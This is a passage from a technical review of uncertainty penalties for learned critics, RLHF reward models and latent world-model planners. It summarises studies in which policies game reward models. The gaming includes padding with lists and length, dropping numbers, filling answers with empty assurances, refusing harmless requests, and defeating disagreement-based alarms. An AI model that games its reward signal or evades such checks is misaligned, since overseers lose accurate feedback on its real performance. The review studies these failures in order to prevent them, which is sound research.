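The shield generally worked well. In a simulated ant task, it cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the return from 248 to 324. In two navigation tasks, costs were higher with the shield than without it at first, but lower by the second or third episode. In HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running robot, the shield cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154.

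To look for an explanation, Kwon and colleagues measured the world model's prediction error, the critic's sensitivity to small changes in the state, and approximately how inconsistent the critic's successive predictions were. HalfCheetah had the largest world-model error, and they suggest that this error made the shield too cautious.

The diagnostics correspond to terms in their main theorem. Under the theorem, the budget left after subtracting the predicted cost shrinks in one step by at most the inconsistency between successive predictions plus an allowance for the world model's error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget, and consistent predictions can still be wrong, as the free coasting at the bottom of the ramp showed. A test of the critics themselves would compare their predicted cost with the actual cost over the rest of the episode.

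Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) say in *BCPPO* that disagreement between critics gives neither the probability of a costly event nor a guaranteed bound on the critic's error, and that agreement doesn't certify that a prediction is right. Their method trains five cost critics on a shared target and penalizes the policy where the critics disagree. Each critic skips a new random fifth of the examples at every update, so every critic eventually sees nearly all the data, and they all have the same gaps in their training data.

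The penalty comes from a formula for pricing financial options, which simplifies here to a constant times the critics' standard deviation. With the default settings, the constant is about 0.002 after weighting, so the standard deviation would have to be about 460 units to add 1 unit to the cost signal that trains the policy. The penalty has no effect when the controller that limits average cost sets its own weight to zero.

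Across 175 training runs on five tasks, no competing method had both a higher average return and a lower average cost in its worst episodes on any task. Hou and colleagues present this as a good balance between reward and caution. But the weight on disagreement is so small that much of the balance could come from the controller, which responds to costs the agent has incurred.

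## What happens when a policy is trained against reward models with uncertainty estimates?

Few of the control studies compared a critic's uncertainty with its error while an agent was exploiting that error. Researchers who train language models have come closer to making this comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can vary how long or how hard the policy optimises. They can also check the scores against a truth that the policy never trains on, either by having a much larger reward model stand in for the people or by using mathematics problems with known answers. As in design optimisation, the dangerous errors are overestimates.

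A reward model's task is easier than a critic's in some respects. It scores a finished answer, so it doesn't have to predict future costs or learn from bootstrapped targets, and the right score doesn't change when the policy does. But engineers usually freeze the reward model while the policy trains, whereas a critic can learn from the costs an agent incurs.

Comparisons also leave part of the score undetermined. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which answer the model prefers, so two reward models can give very different scores and still agree on every comparison. A critic trained on costs doesn't have this ambiguity. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024, revised 2026), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan scored pairs of answers with ten identically trained reward models. On reasoning questions, the median variance of the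 preferred answer's score was 4.44, but the median variance of the gap between the two answers' scores was 0.01. On chat questions, the figures were 3.81 and 1.38. Disagreement computed from raw scores can therefore consist mostly of offsets that don't affect which answer is preferred.

### Measuring overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that most later studies copy. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while recording the gold score.

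They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 8.4 nats for $n = 12{,}500$.

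The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even though the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the change in the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

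If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, so the optimiser's curse wouldn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues infer that some errors must have a different form. For example, errors might grow as answers become less like the training data, in which case a good uncertainty estimate should grow too.

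More training data delays the fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out by how much, using a simple model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move at most $K$ nats from a start that ignores the scores, a standard inequality limits its average gain, for every positive $t$, to

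$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose a second limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best answer covered. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the two limits together are

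$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300 relevant comparisons, the limit stops rising at 6.4 nats, about the same optimization pressure as choosing the best of 1,600 answers. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation. The limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, including computing an uncertainty estimate from them. Within this model, such an estimate can at best stop the policy from getting worse after the limit stops rising.

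### Does disagreement find the errors before anyone optimises?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles of reward models without training a policy against them. The models predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, with its own randomly initialized final layer, and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

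The researchers trained one model on the full set of human choices and treated it as an oracle. They drew labels at random from the oracle's probabilities and trained the ensembles on a subset of them. Because they knew the oracle's probability for every pair, they could measure a model's error exactly, separate from the randomness in people's choices. They then ranked the pairs by ensemble disagreement and by error and compared the two rankings.

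The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error had a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two pairs, the one with more disagreement also had the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models' probabilities were well calibrated on average against human choices, so a test of average calibration would not have revealed this weak correlation.

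The ensembles also didn't help to choose which comparisons people should label. Selecting 4,096 pairs by disagreement didn't produce a better reward model than selecting them at random. The weak correlation suggests that this was largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor, although the result alone could also mean that all the pairs were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model.

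### Penalising disagreement during training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got much better results when they used ensembles to train policies in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people.

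They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never began to fall under either of the last two rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

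Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the reward models during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, the variance among the five scores rose almost threefold when the policy trained on their mean. With noisy labels, it started much higher and rose about 2.5-fold. Disagreement therefore increased as the policy exploited the reward models, which is necessary for it to serve as a warning sign. But these are averages over many answers, so they don't show whether the answers with the most disagreement were the ones the reward models overrated.

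When the policy was trained with the variance penalty on noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty prevented exploitation. The higher gold scores support this interpretation, but the small rise in variance alone doesn't, because the penalty selects for low disagreement. Without a KL penalty, these policies still overoptimised to some extent, and the disagreement gave little indication of it.

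### Errors that every reward model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that an ensemble would be more useful if its members had different pretraining. The team pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of online posts, and factually accurate news summaries. The data came from human annotators rather than a gold model.

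The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed more in how they rated the answers that optimisation selected. When one model picked the best of several answers, models with different pretraining rated its choice lower than models that shared its pretraining. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning would therefore miss some of the overestimate.

Ensembles worked better when their reward models differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. With the largest reward models and best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen using a pretraining-varied ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This compares with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. As in Afrin and Shihab's test with five judges, taking the plain mean of the scores usually worked about as well as combining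 them more cautiously.

Eisenstein and colleagues had each policy write five summaries per post. During reinforcement learning, their reward models also increasingly disagreed about how to rank the summaries, especially when the KL penalty was small and the reward models had been pretrained differently. But part of this increase may not reflect growing error. If a policy comes to write five very similar summaries, the reward models could rank them differently while all giving them the same undeserved bonus for length.

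The researchers then looked for behaviors that policies had learned by exploiting the reward models. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. News summaries from policies trained for accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since leaving out details reduces the chance of error.

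Policies trained against the individual reward models mostly developed the same habits. The habit of using lists developed to a similar degree with three of the five members. A penalty on disagreement might have limited that habit somewhat, but the published analysis doesn't test this because it uses the mean. The penalty could do much less about length or missing numbers, which every member rewarded. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same way once answers are far from the training data.

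Both teams found that ensembles help and that reinforcement learning can still exploit them. Coste and colleagues say ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues stress the overoptimisation that remains. Much of this difference comes from what each experiment could detect. In a gold-model design, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. If it scores long answers higher, a policy that writes long answers has really improved, and the reward models have no shared error about length to find. Human data can contain a slight preference for longer answers that people would not want a policy to take to extremes.

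The choice of judge matters for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a separate language model not trained on them, which detected more exploitation. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every strength of KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues compared scores along a training run, when a policy may not yet have fully exploited the reward model.

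### Evaluators from different model families

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used more varied evaluators to train a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of its probability of replying "Yes". When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the correct answers. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with repeated answers and empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

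They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again while the average reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the answers were wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts don't report how much the four evaluators disagreed, but the form of the reward limits how much they could. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so if four of them average $-m$, none can be lower than $-4m$, and their standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{3}\,m$. At an average of −0.05, even the evaluator with the lowest score must give "Yes" a probability of at least 82%. So if the reward gets close enough to its maximum, disagreement has to fall, whether the answers are right or wrong. An alarm based on disagreement would then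 be least likely to go off when the policy was exploiting the evaluators most. It isn't clear how close the reward came to its maximum in these runs, and "most" leaves room for an evaluator that disagreed. The experiment also used the plain mean, so it doesn't show how a penalty for disagreement would have performed.

A small amount of outside evidence helped more than the extra evaluators did. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly when they did so for 1%.

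*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also reports that exploitation rose with disagreement, but its evidence is weak. The researchers prepared a policy with three levels of caution, then trained each version against three reward models. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and their measure of exploitation rose in the same order. Three unrelated values would match that order by chance one time in six. The paper also describes the gap between normalised proxy and true reward as negative throughout, although its measure of exploitation counts only positive gaps.

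### Dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it

A penalty assumes that an uncertain answer is probably worse than it looks. Another approach is to let uncertain scores influence the policy less, whether they are high or low. In experiments from 2025, *Risk-Aware Alignment* compared policies by their risk of ending up worse than the starting policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained 80 small language models in the ordinary way and 80 with a constraint that kept them closer to the starting policy where ten reward models disagreed. A separate, larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The average true reward was statistically the same in both groups, but the results varied much less with the constraint, and the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

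In their other experiments, the researchers prompted a language model to give a range of scores for each text and defined the true score as the midpoint of that range. This makes the model right on average by definition, so these experiments can't show what happens when its errors are systematic.

The 2026 revision of *Risk-Aware Alignment* derives the best weighting under the assumption that scores are right on average. A simplified case shows the reasoning. Suppose prompt $i$ has two answers, and the better one leads by a true gap $r_i$. The reward models report a gap $R_i$, which is normally distributed around $r_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, independently of the other prompts. The policy shifts probability towards the answer that looks better, by an amount $w_i R_i$. Its total true gain is

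$$G = \sum_i w_i r_i R_i$$

This has mean $\sum_i w_i r_i^2$ and variance $\sum_i w_i^2 r_i^2 \sigma_i^2$. The risk that $G$ is negative depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 r_i^2 \sigma_i^2}} \le \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

and the two sides are equal when $w_i$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. The safest policy therefore divides each reported gap by its variance.

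Suppose there are two prompts, each with a true gap of 1, and the reward models' estimates of the gap have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 5 on the second. Weighting the prompts equally gives a 35% risk of making the policy worse, and dividing by the variance lowers the risk to 15%. But if all the reward models share an error on the first prompt, so that their estimates there average −1 with the same standard deviation, the risk is 50% with equal weights and 83% after dividing by the variance. The risk rises because dividing by the variance gives the most weight to the prompt where the reward models agree on the wrong answer.

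The full method scores each answer by its distance from a weighted average for the prompt, divided by the answer's variance. An uncertain answer then counts as roughly average, much as in Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimiser's curse. The researchers trained two language models with 20 reward models and used the gold model from Coste and colleagues' experiments as the truth. The table shows the risk that a trained policy scores below the starting policy, for the smallest and largest movement from the starting policy that they allowed.

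| Policy | Allowed movement | No use of variance | Subtracting 0.1 × variance | Dividing by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 8 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 64% | 62% | 5% |

Subtracting the variance, as Coste and colleagues had done, made almost no difference to this risk. This is compatible with their results, which concern the average gold score, but it shows that the benefit of a penalty depends on the models and the measure. Dividing by the variance worked far better on the larger policy, so the variance contained useful information about random differences between reward models. Neither paper reports whether the variance rose or fell as individual policies got worse.

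### Bayesian reward models and distance from familiar answers

Bayesian methods can estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a Laplace approximation to the relatively few weights they had fine-tuned. They subtracted either the standard deviation or the variance from the predicted score and tested the result with best-of-$n$ sampling, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

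Without the penalty, the gold score began to fall at large $n$. The penalty reduced this fall considerably. The penalty also grew with $n$, so uncertainty rose with optimisation pressure, as it had in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. This is encouraging, because searching over more answers might instead have found ones whose uncertainty was too low.

However, best-of-$n$ is an easy test because every candidate is an answer that the starting policy could plausibly have written. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting policy almost never would. In the paper's opening example of this, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model ended up repeating phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. This text scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model. The experiments don't test whether the Bayesian penalty would have caught it.

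Yang and colleagues also combined their method with an ensemble. They calculated the variance of the ensemble's mean by assuming that the members' errors were independent. If five members have equal variances, the formula gives a standard deviation about 2.2 times smaller than one member's. But the members shared a pretrained model and training data, so their errors were probably correlated, which would make the true reduction smaller. The formula also ignores how much the members' predictions disagree.

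*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests reinforcement learning with a single network that predicts a distribution of scores. An uncertainty penalty is subtracted from the reward during training. This significantly delayed the decline in performance and gave the highest win rate of the methods compared. With an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to refuse harmless requests. The delay is useful if engineers stop training in time, but the penalty did not prevent the decline.

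Ensembles that need less compute have given mixed results. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three final layers and found much less overoptimisation than with a single final layer. Yang and colleagues cite another study in which last-layer ensembles brought only limited improvement, and similar critics were unreliable in Ghasemipour and colleagues' mazes. Reward models don't have to carry uncertainty back from later steps to earlier ones, so sharing a network may do less harm in a reward model than in a critic.

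Another option is to measure how unfamiliar an answer is, without asking whether several models disagree about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are far from those of the starting policy's answers. To see why this could help with shared error, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features $h$ and that the learned weights are wrong by $\delta$. Let $\Sigma$ describe how the features vary over familiar answers, so that the mean squared error there is $\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta$, and suppose this is at most $B$. Then the error on any answer satisfies

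$$|\delta^\top h| \le \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

The second square root measures how far the answer is from familiar ones, and it has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty described for critics. The bound holds even if every reward model has the same error $\delta$. A penalty based on the bound could therefore discourage a policy from writing ever longer summaries, even if all the reward models gave them high scores.

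Like other penalties, this one discourages good but unfamiliar answers. The bound holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. If a fluent wrong solution has features similar to those of a correct one, the distance stays small and the bound no longer limits the error.

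## Has the signal been tested in planners built on latent world models?

A latent world model turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how actions will change those numbers. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted states have a low cost. These planners are the closest existing systems to LeCun's design, but most have no learned critic. They score plans with a hand-written cost or by the distance to a goal, and any uncertainty they estimate is usually in the world model's predictions.

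### World-model error and critic error

Suppose a plan leads to state $s$, but the world model predicts state $\hat s$. A planner with a critic then expects a future cost of $V(\hat s)$, while the true cost is $J(s)$. The error has two parts:

$$V(\hat s) - J(s) = \left[V(\hat s) - V(s)\right] + \left[V(s) - J(s)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the world model's error on the critic's output, and the second is the critic's divergence from the true cost. Disagreement among several world models can indicate only the first.

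Suppose five world models all correctly predict that the robot will be on the ramp after one step. They agree, and the first bracket is zero, but the critic still outputs 0 for a state whose true cost is 4. A penalty on world-model disagreement would not change the robot's choice. In a two-step simulation, the world models may instead disagree about where the ramp leads, which makes the plan's cost uncertain even though the critic is right about the ditch.

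### Driving in dense traffic

The earliest of these tests had no critic. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a driving policy on 45 minutes of highway traffic-camera recordings containing 5,596 cars. Their world model predicted the car's position and velocity and an overhead image of its surroundings. The cost was hand-written, with one term for getting close to other cars and another for overlapping the lane markings.

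They estimated uncertainty with dropout, running the world model $K$ times on the same input. The uncertainty is the variance of the $K$ predictions, summed over every number $j$ in the output:

$$U = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_k\left(f_k(s, a, z)_j\right)$$

The random input $z$ stands for whatever the past doesn't determine, such as whether the car ahead will brake. All $K$ runs use the same $z$, so $U$ leaves out that randomness and measures only epistemic uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues then trained the policy to minimise the total of the hand-written cost plus a multiple of $U$, by following gradients back through the simulated steps.

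| Policy | Average distance driven | Reached the end of the road | Predicted cost | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 14.9 m | 0% | 0.05 | 1,081.2 |
| With the penalty | 168.8 m | 73.5% | 0.13 | 0.4 |

Without the penalty, the policy had a lower predicted cost but never reached the end of the road. A car that held its speed and direction got there 16% of the time. The uncertainty $U$ was about 2,700 times as high for the policy trained without the penalty as for the one trained with it, so it did detect the exploitation. The high value is better evidence of this than the low one, because the penalty trained the second policy to keep $U$ low. These averages also don't show whether $U$ was higher in the quarter of runs where the second policy failed.

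Some of the benefit may come from staying close to recorded driving. Henaff and colleagues also trained policies to match the recorded trajectories, without using $U$. With a world model that had no random input, these policies reached the end of the road 63.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for policies trained with the uncertainty penalty. With a random input, the trajectory-matching policies succeeded only 4.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for those trained with the penalty. In all these tests, the other cars replayed their recorded paths and did not react to the controlled car.

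### PLDM's disagreement cost

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, introduced PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun proposed, which learns to predict latent states without reconstructing images. PLDM has no critic. If $h$ is the encoder that produces latent states, $g$ the goal image and $\hat z_t$ the latent state predicted for step $t$, the cost of a plan is

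$$\sum_t \lVert h(g) - \hat z_t \rVert$$

In the February 2025 version of the paper, the planner uses this distance alone, so there is no comparison with and without an uncertainty term. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) describes PLDM as also having an ensemble disagreement cost. Such a cost is the variance across several predictors' latent states along a plan, so it would again measure the world model's uncertainty.

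One of Sobal and colleagues' experiments shows where penalizing disagreement between predictors could do harm. An agent had to travel between two rooms joined by a door. PLDM succeeded 79.6% of the time when its 3 million recorded steps included trips through the door, and 34.4% when they didn't. In the second case, every route to the goal includes a movement missing from the data. If the predictors disagreed about that movement, the penalty would discourage the only plans that could work.

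Arnez and Gomez-Villa also treat ensemble disagreement as a rough estimate of information gain, which an agent would seek out rather than avoid. Researchers have tried both rewarding and penalizing disagreement.

### Bonus or penalty?

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, compared the two on the same signal. They used LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, and a planner that samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. Each plan got four predictions with dropout on. If $\bar z$ is the mean of the four predicted final states, $z_g$ the latent state of the goal and $U$ the spread of the predictions, the planner minimised

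$$\lVert \bar z - z_g \rVert^2 - \beta U$$

A positive $\beta$ rewards disagreement and a negative one penalises it. Each setting ran for 5,000 episodes on each of four tasks.

At a weight of 10, the bonus lowered success by 3.5 to 54.7 percentage points, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the world model was frozen and couldn't learn from what the agent discovered.

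The penalty had smaller and less consistent effects. At a weight of 20, success rose by 2.4 points on reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, by 1.4 on moving a cube with a robot arm and by 0.2 on pushing a block, but fell by 4.7 on travelling between two rooms. Raising the weight to 50 helped the two-jointed arm a little more, but lowered success by 13.4 points in the two rooms and by 4.5 on block pushing. An engineer would therefore have to tune the penalty for each task, and even then the gains were small.

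Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, got better results from a bonus. Their world model produces a different prediction for each random input, and $U$ is the variance of ten predictions. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to find a fridge, the bonus raised the success rate from 71.7% to 80.0% over 60 episodes. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, success rose from 1 episode in 6 to 5 in 6. When the fridge was almost fully visible, success fell from 21 in 22 to 19 in 22, a difference that could easily be chance. LeWorldModel succeeded 45.0% of the time, so most of the improvement over it came from the new world model without the bonus.

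The two papers' results don't conflict, because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues varied the network and measured how much its predictions changed. Feng and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the random input, which is the variation that Henaff and colleagues left out of their penalty. In the kitchen, this variation reflects a fact the robot can check by turning round. It doesn't measure whether the trained network is wrong, so the network could still be confidently wrong when the variation is low.

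Both papers use the world model's uncertainty. The earlier *Learning to Plan Optimistically* comes closer to a critic's uncertainty. Its algorithm uses an ensemble of latent models and encourages exploration by giving the agent a bonus for uncertainty about long-term reward.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a planner can use disagreement to decide when to stop searching. Searching too long hurt DINO-WM, a planner that uses image features from a pretrained network, on a task that involved getting past a wall. Its success rate peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Scoring each plan with five random predictions instead of one raised success after 30 rounds to 50.8%. As with ensembles of reward models, using several predictions helped even when disagreement wasn't used as a warning.

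They prove that no stopping rule based only on the predicted costs can be reliable in general. The predicted cost can fall identically in two tasks while success peaks early in one and late in the other. The rule must stop at the same round in both, so it stops at the wrong time in at least one. The proof doesn't cover rules that also use disagreement, because disagreement adds information beyond the predicted costs.

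The alarm stops the search when disagreement among the best plans exceeds its lowest value so far by a chosen factor. On the cube task, the planner succeeded 71.3% of the time when it stopped after 10 rounds and 61.0% when it always ran all 30. An adaptive stopping rule based only on the cost reached 67.0%. Adding the alarm to that rule gave 68.7%, 64.0% or 66.7%, depending on the factor. At block pushing, adding the alarm with a factor of 1.3 cut success to 69.3%, compared with 92–98% for the rule alone. Four other detectors, three of them based on disagreement, could not reliably distinguish harmful search from useful search either.

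This tests an alarm more directly than most of the control studies do, and the result is discouraging. The test is limited, though, because the signal came from dropout in one world model, each setting had only 150 episodes, and the planner scored plans by distance to the goal instead of using a critic.

Another experiment removed one corner of a two-room world from the training data and then placed goals there. The agent reached 37.2% of these goals, compared with 87.2% for an agent whose data had lost the same number of episodes at random. A disagreement penalty raised success by 20 points in one training sample and lowered it by 4 in another. Updating the world model on the steps the agent took raised success to 56.0%. Some of that gain may not come from better predictions, because updating on shuffled targets also raised success, to 46.4%.

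### What goal-directed data leave out

A world model can also lack data on some actions in states that the agent visits often. A planner compares several actions from one state, but a recording shows only the action that the agent took. An expert heading for a goal takes nearly the same action each time it reaches a given state. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Actions from One State* that such data may not reveal what the other actions would have done.

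Their argument assumes that, near a given state, the outcome is $u(s) + Ba$, where $u(s)$ is the effect of the state and the matrix $B$ gives the effect of the action. Suppose the expert always takes the action $a = -M r(s)$, where $r(s)$ is a list of the state's features. Now take any matrix $\Delta$, and replace $B$ with $B + \Delta$ and $u(s)$ with $u(s) + \Delta M r(s)$. The new prediction for the expert's action is

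$$u(s) + \Delta M r(s) - (B + \Delta) M r(s) = u(s) - B M r(s)$$

which is the same as before. The two world models fit every recording equally well, however many there are, but they make different predictions about other actions. An ensemble would reveal this only if its members settled on different values of $\Delta$.

On three simulated tasks, Wu and colleagues found that a world model trained only on recorded behaviour predicted the effect of changing an action no better than a constant guess. They then reset the simulator to recorded states and ran two different actions from each. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels $u(s)$ and leaves the effect of the action. Together with a second change to the training, 1,000 to 2,000 such pairs per task raised planning success by up to 14% over LeWorldModel. In a separate test, adding 1,024 pairs helped more than adding 1.2 million steps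 of recorded behaviour. Collecting these pairs requires exact resets, which engineers usually can't do with a real robot.

Wu and colleagues also bound how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. Much like the basic guarantee for uncertainty penalties, their bound depends on the largest prediction error over all the plans compared, so accurate predictions for the recorded actions are not enough to guarantee that the chosen plan is close to the best.

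A good representation of the state doesn't solve this problem. In Arnez and Gomez-Villa's summary, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) found that a JEPA recovers the variables that describe the world, up to a linear map, if its latent states match across related observations and follow a normal distribution. But a world model can represent the current state faithfully and still be wrong about actions that never varied in its data.

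### Critics inside latent planners

Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee that the distance to a goal is a sensible cost. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove this with a change of coordinates. Let $E$ be an encoder and $f$ a predictor that is always right, so that $f(E(s), a) = E(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. For any invertible matrix $A$, define a new encoder $AE(s)$ and a new predictor $Af(A^{-1}z, a)$. Then

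$$A f\left(A^{-1} A E(s), a\right) = A f(E(s), a) = A E(s')$$

so the new world model is also always right. But $A$ can change which goal is nearer. If two goals lie at (1, 0) and (0, 2) from the current state, the first is nearer. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold puts them at (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the second is nearer. An ensemble of perfect world models would show no disagreement in either case. This error is in the cost, so world-model uncertainty can't reveal it.

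One remedy is a learned critic. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) assign a fixed cost of 1 to every step spent away from the goal. They train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the discounted sum of these costs, which makes the encoder part of the critic. With a distance that can differ between the two directions of travel, the success rate rose from 89% to 96% on one wall task, from 55% to 71% on another with smaller movements, and from 54% to 63% in mazes.

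Destrade and colleagues infer from the remaining failures that their critic is inaccurate, especially for distant goals. One reason is that the training data contain few examples of any particular distant pair of states. Another is the discount factor $\gamma$. Moving from $k+1$ to $k$ steps from the goal lowers the true cost by $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the drop is 0.90 at $k=10$ but only 0.05 at $k=300$, so a small error in the critic can hide which way leads to the goal. Destrade and colleagues don't estimate the critic's uncertainty, so their experiments can't show whether it would have been higher for distant goals.

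Sommer and Schilling train a separate critic to predict the remaining cost to the goal. Their system, RP1, also learns to use the critic's prediction and its gradient to improve a plan, but it receives no estimate of the critic's uncertainty. They tested the critic with conventional planners too, the most thorough of which, the cross-entropy method (CEM), simulates 9,000 plans per decision. The table compares CEM's success with LeWorldModel when it minimised the distance to the goal and when it minimised the critic's prediction.

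| Task | Distance to the goal | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Two-jointed arm, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Two-jointed arm, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% |

The critic helped a great deal where a short distance could still require a long detour, but it hurt on the arm task. Using the critic hardly affected two less successful planners on the arm task, and both then did better than CEM with the same critic. A plausible explanation is that CEM searched hard enough to find states where the critic's prediction was too low. RP1 did even better on that task, reaching 100% and 95.3% with nine simulated plans per decision. The result therefore depends on both the critic's errors and the search method, since different methods find different errors.

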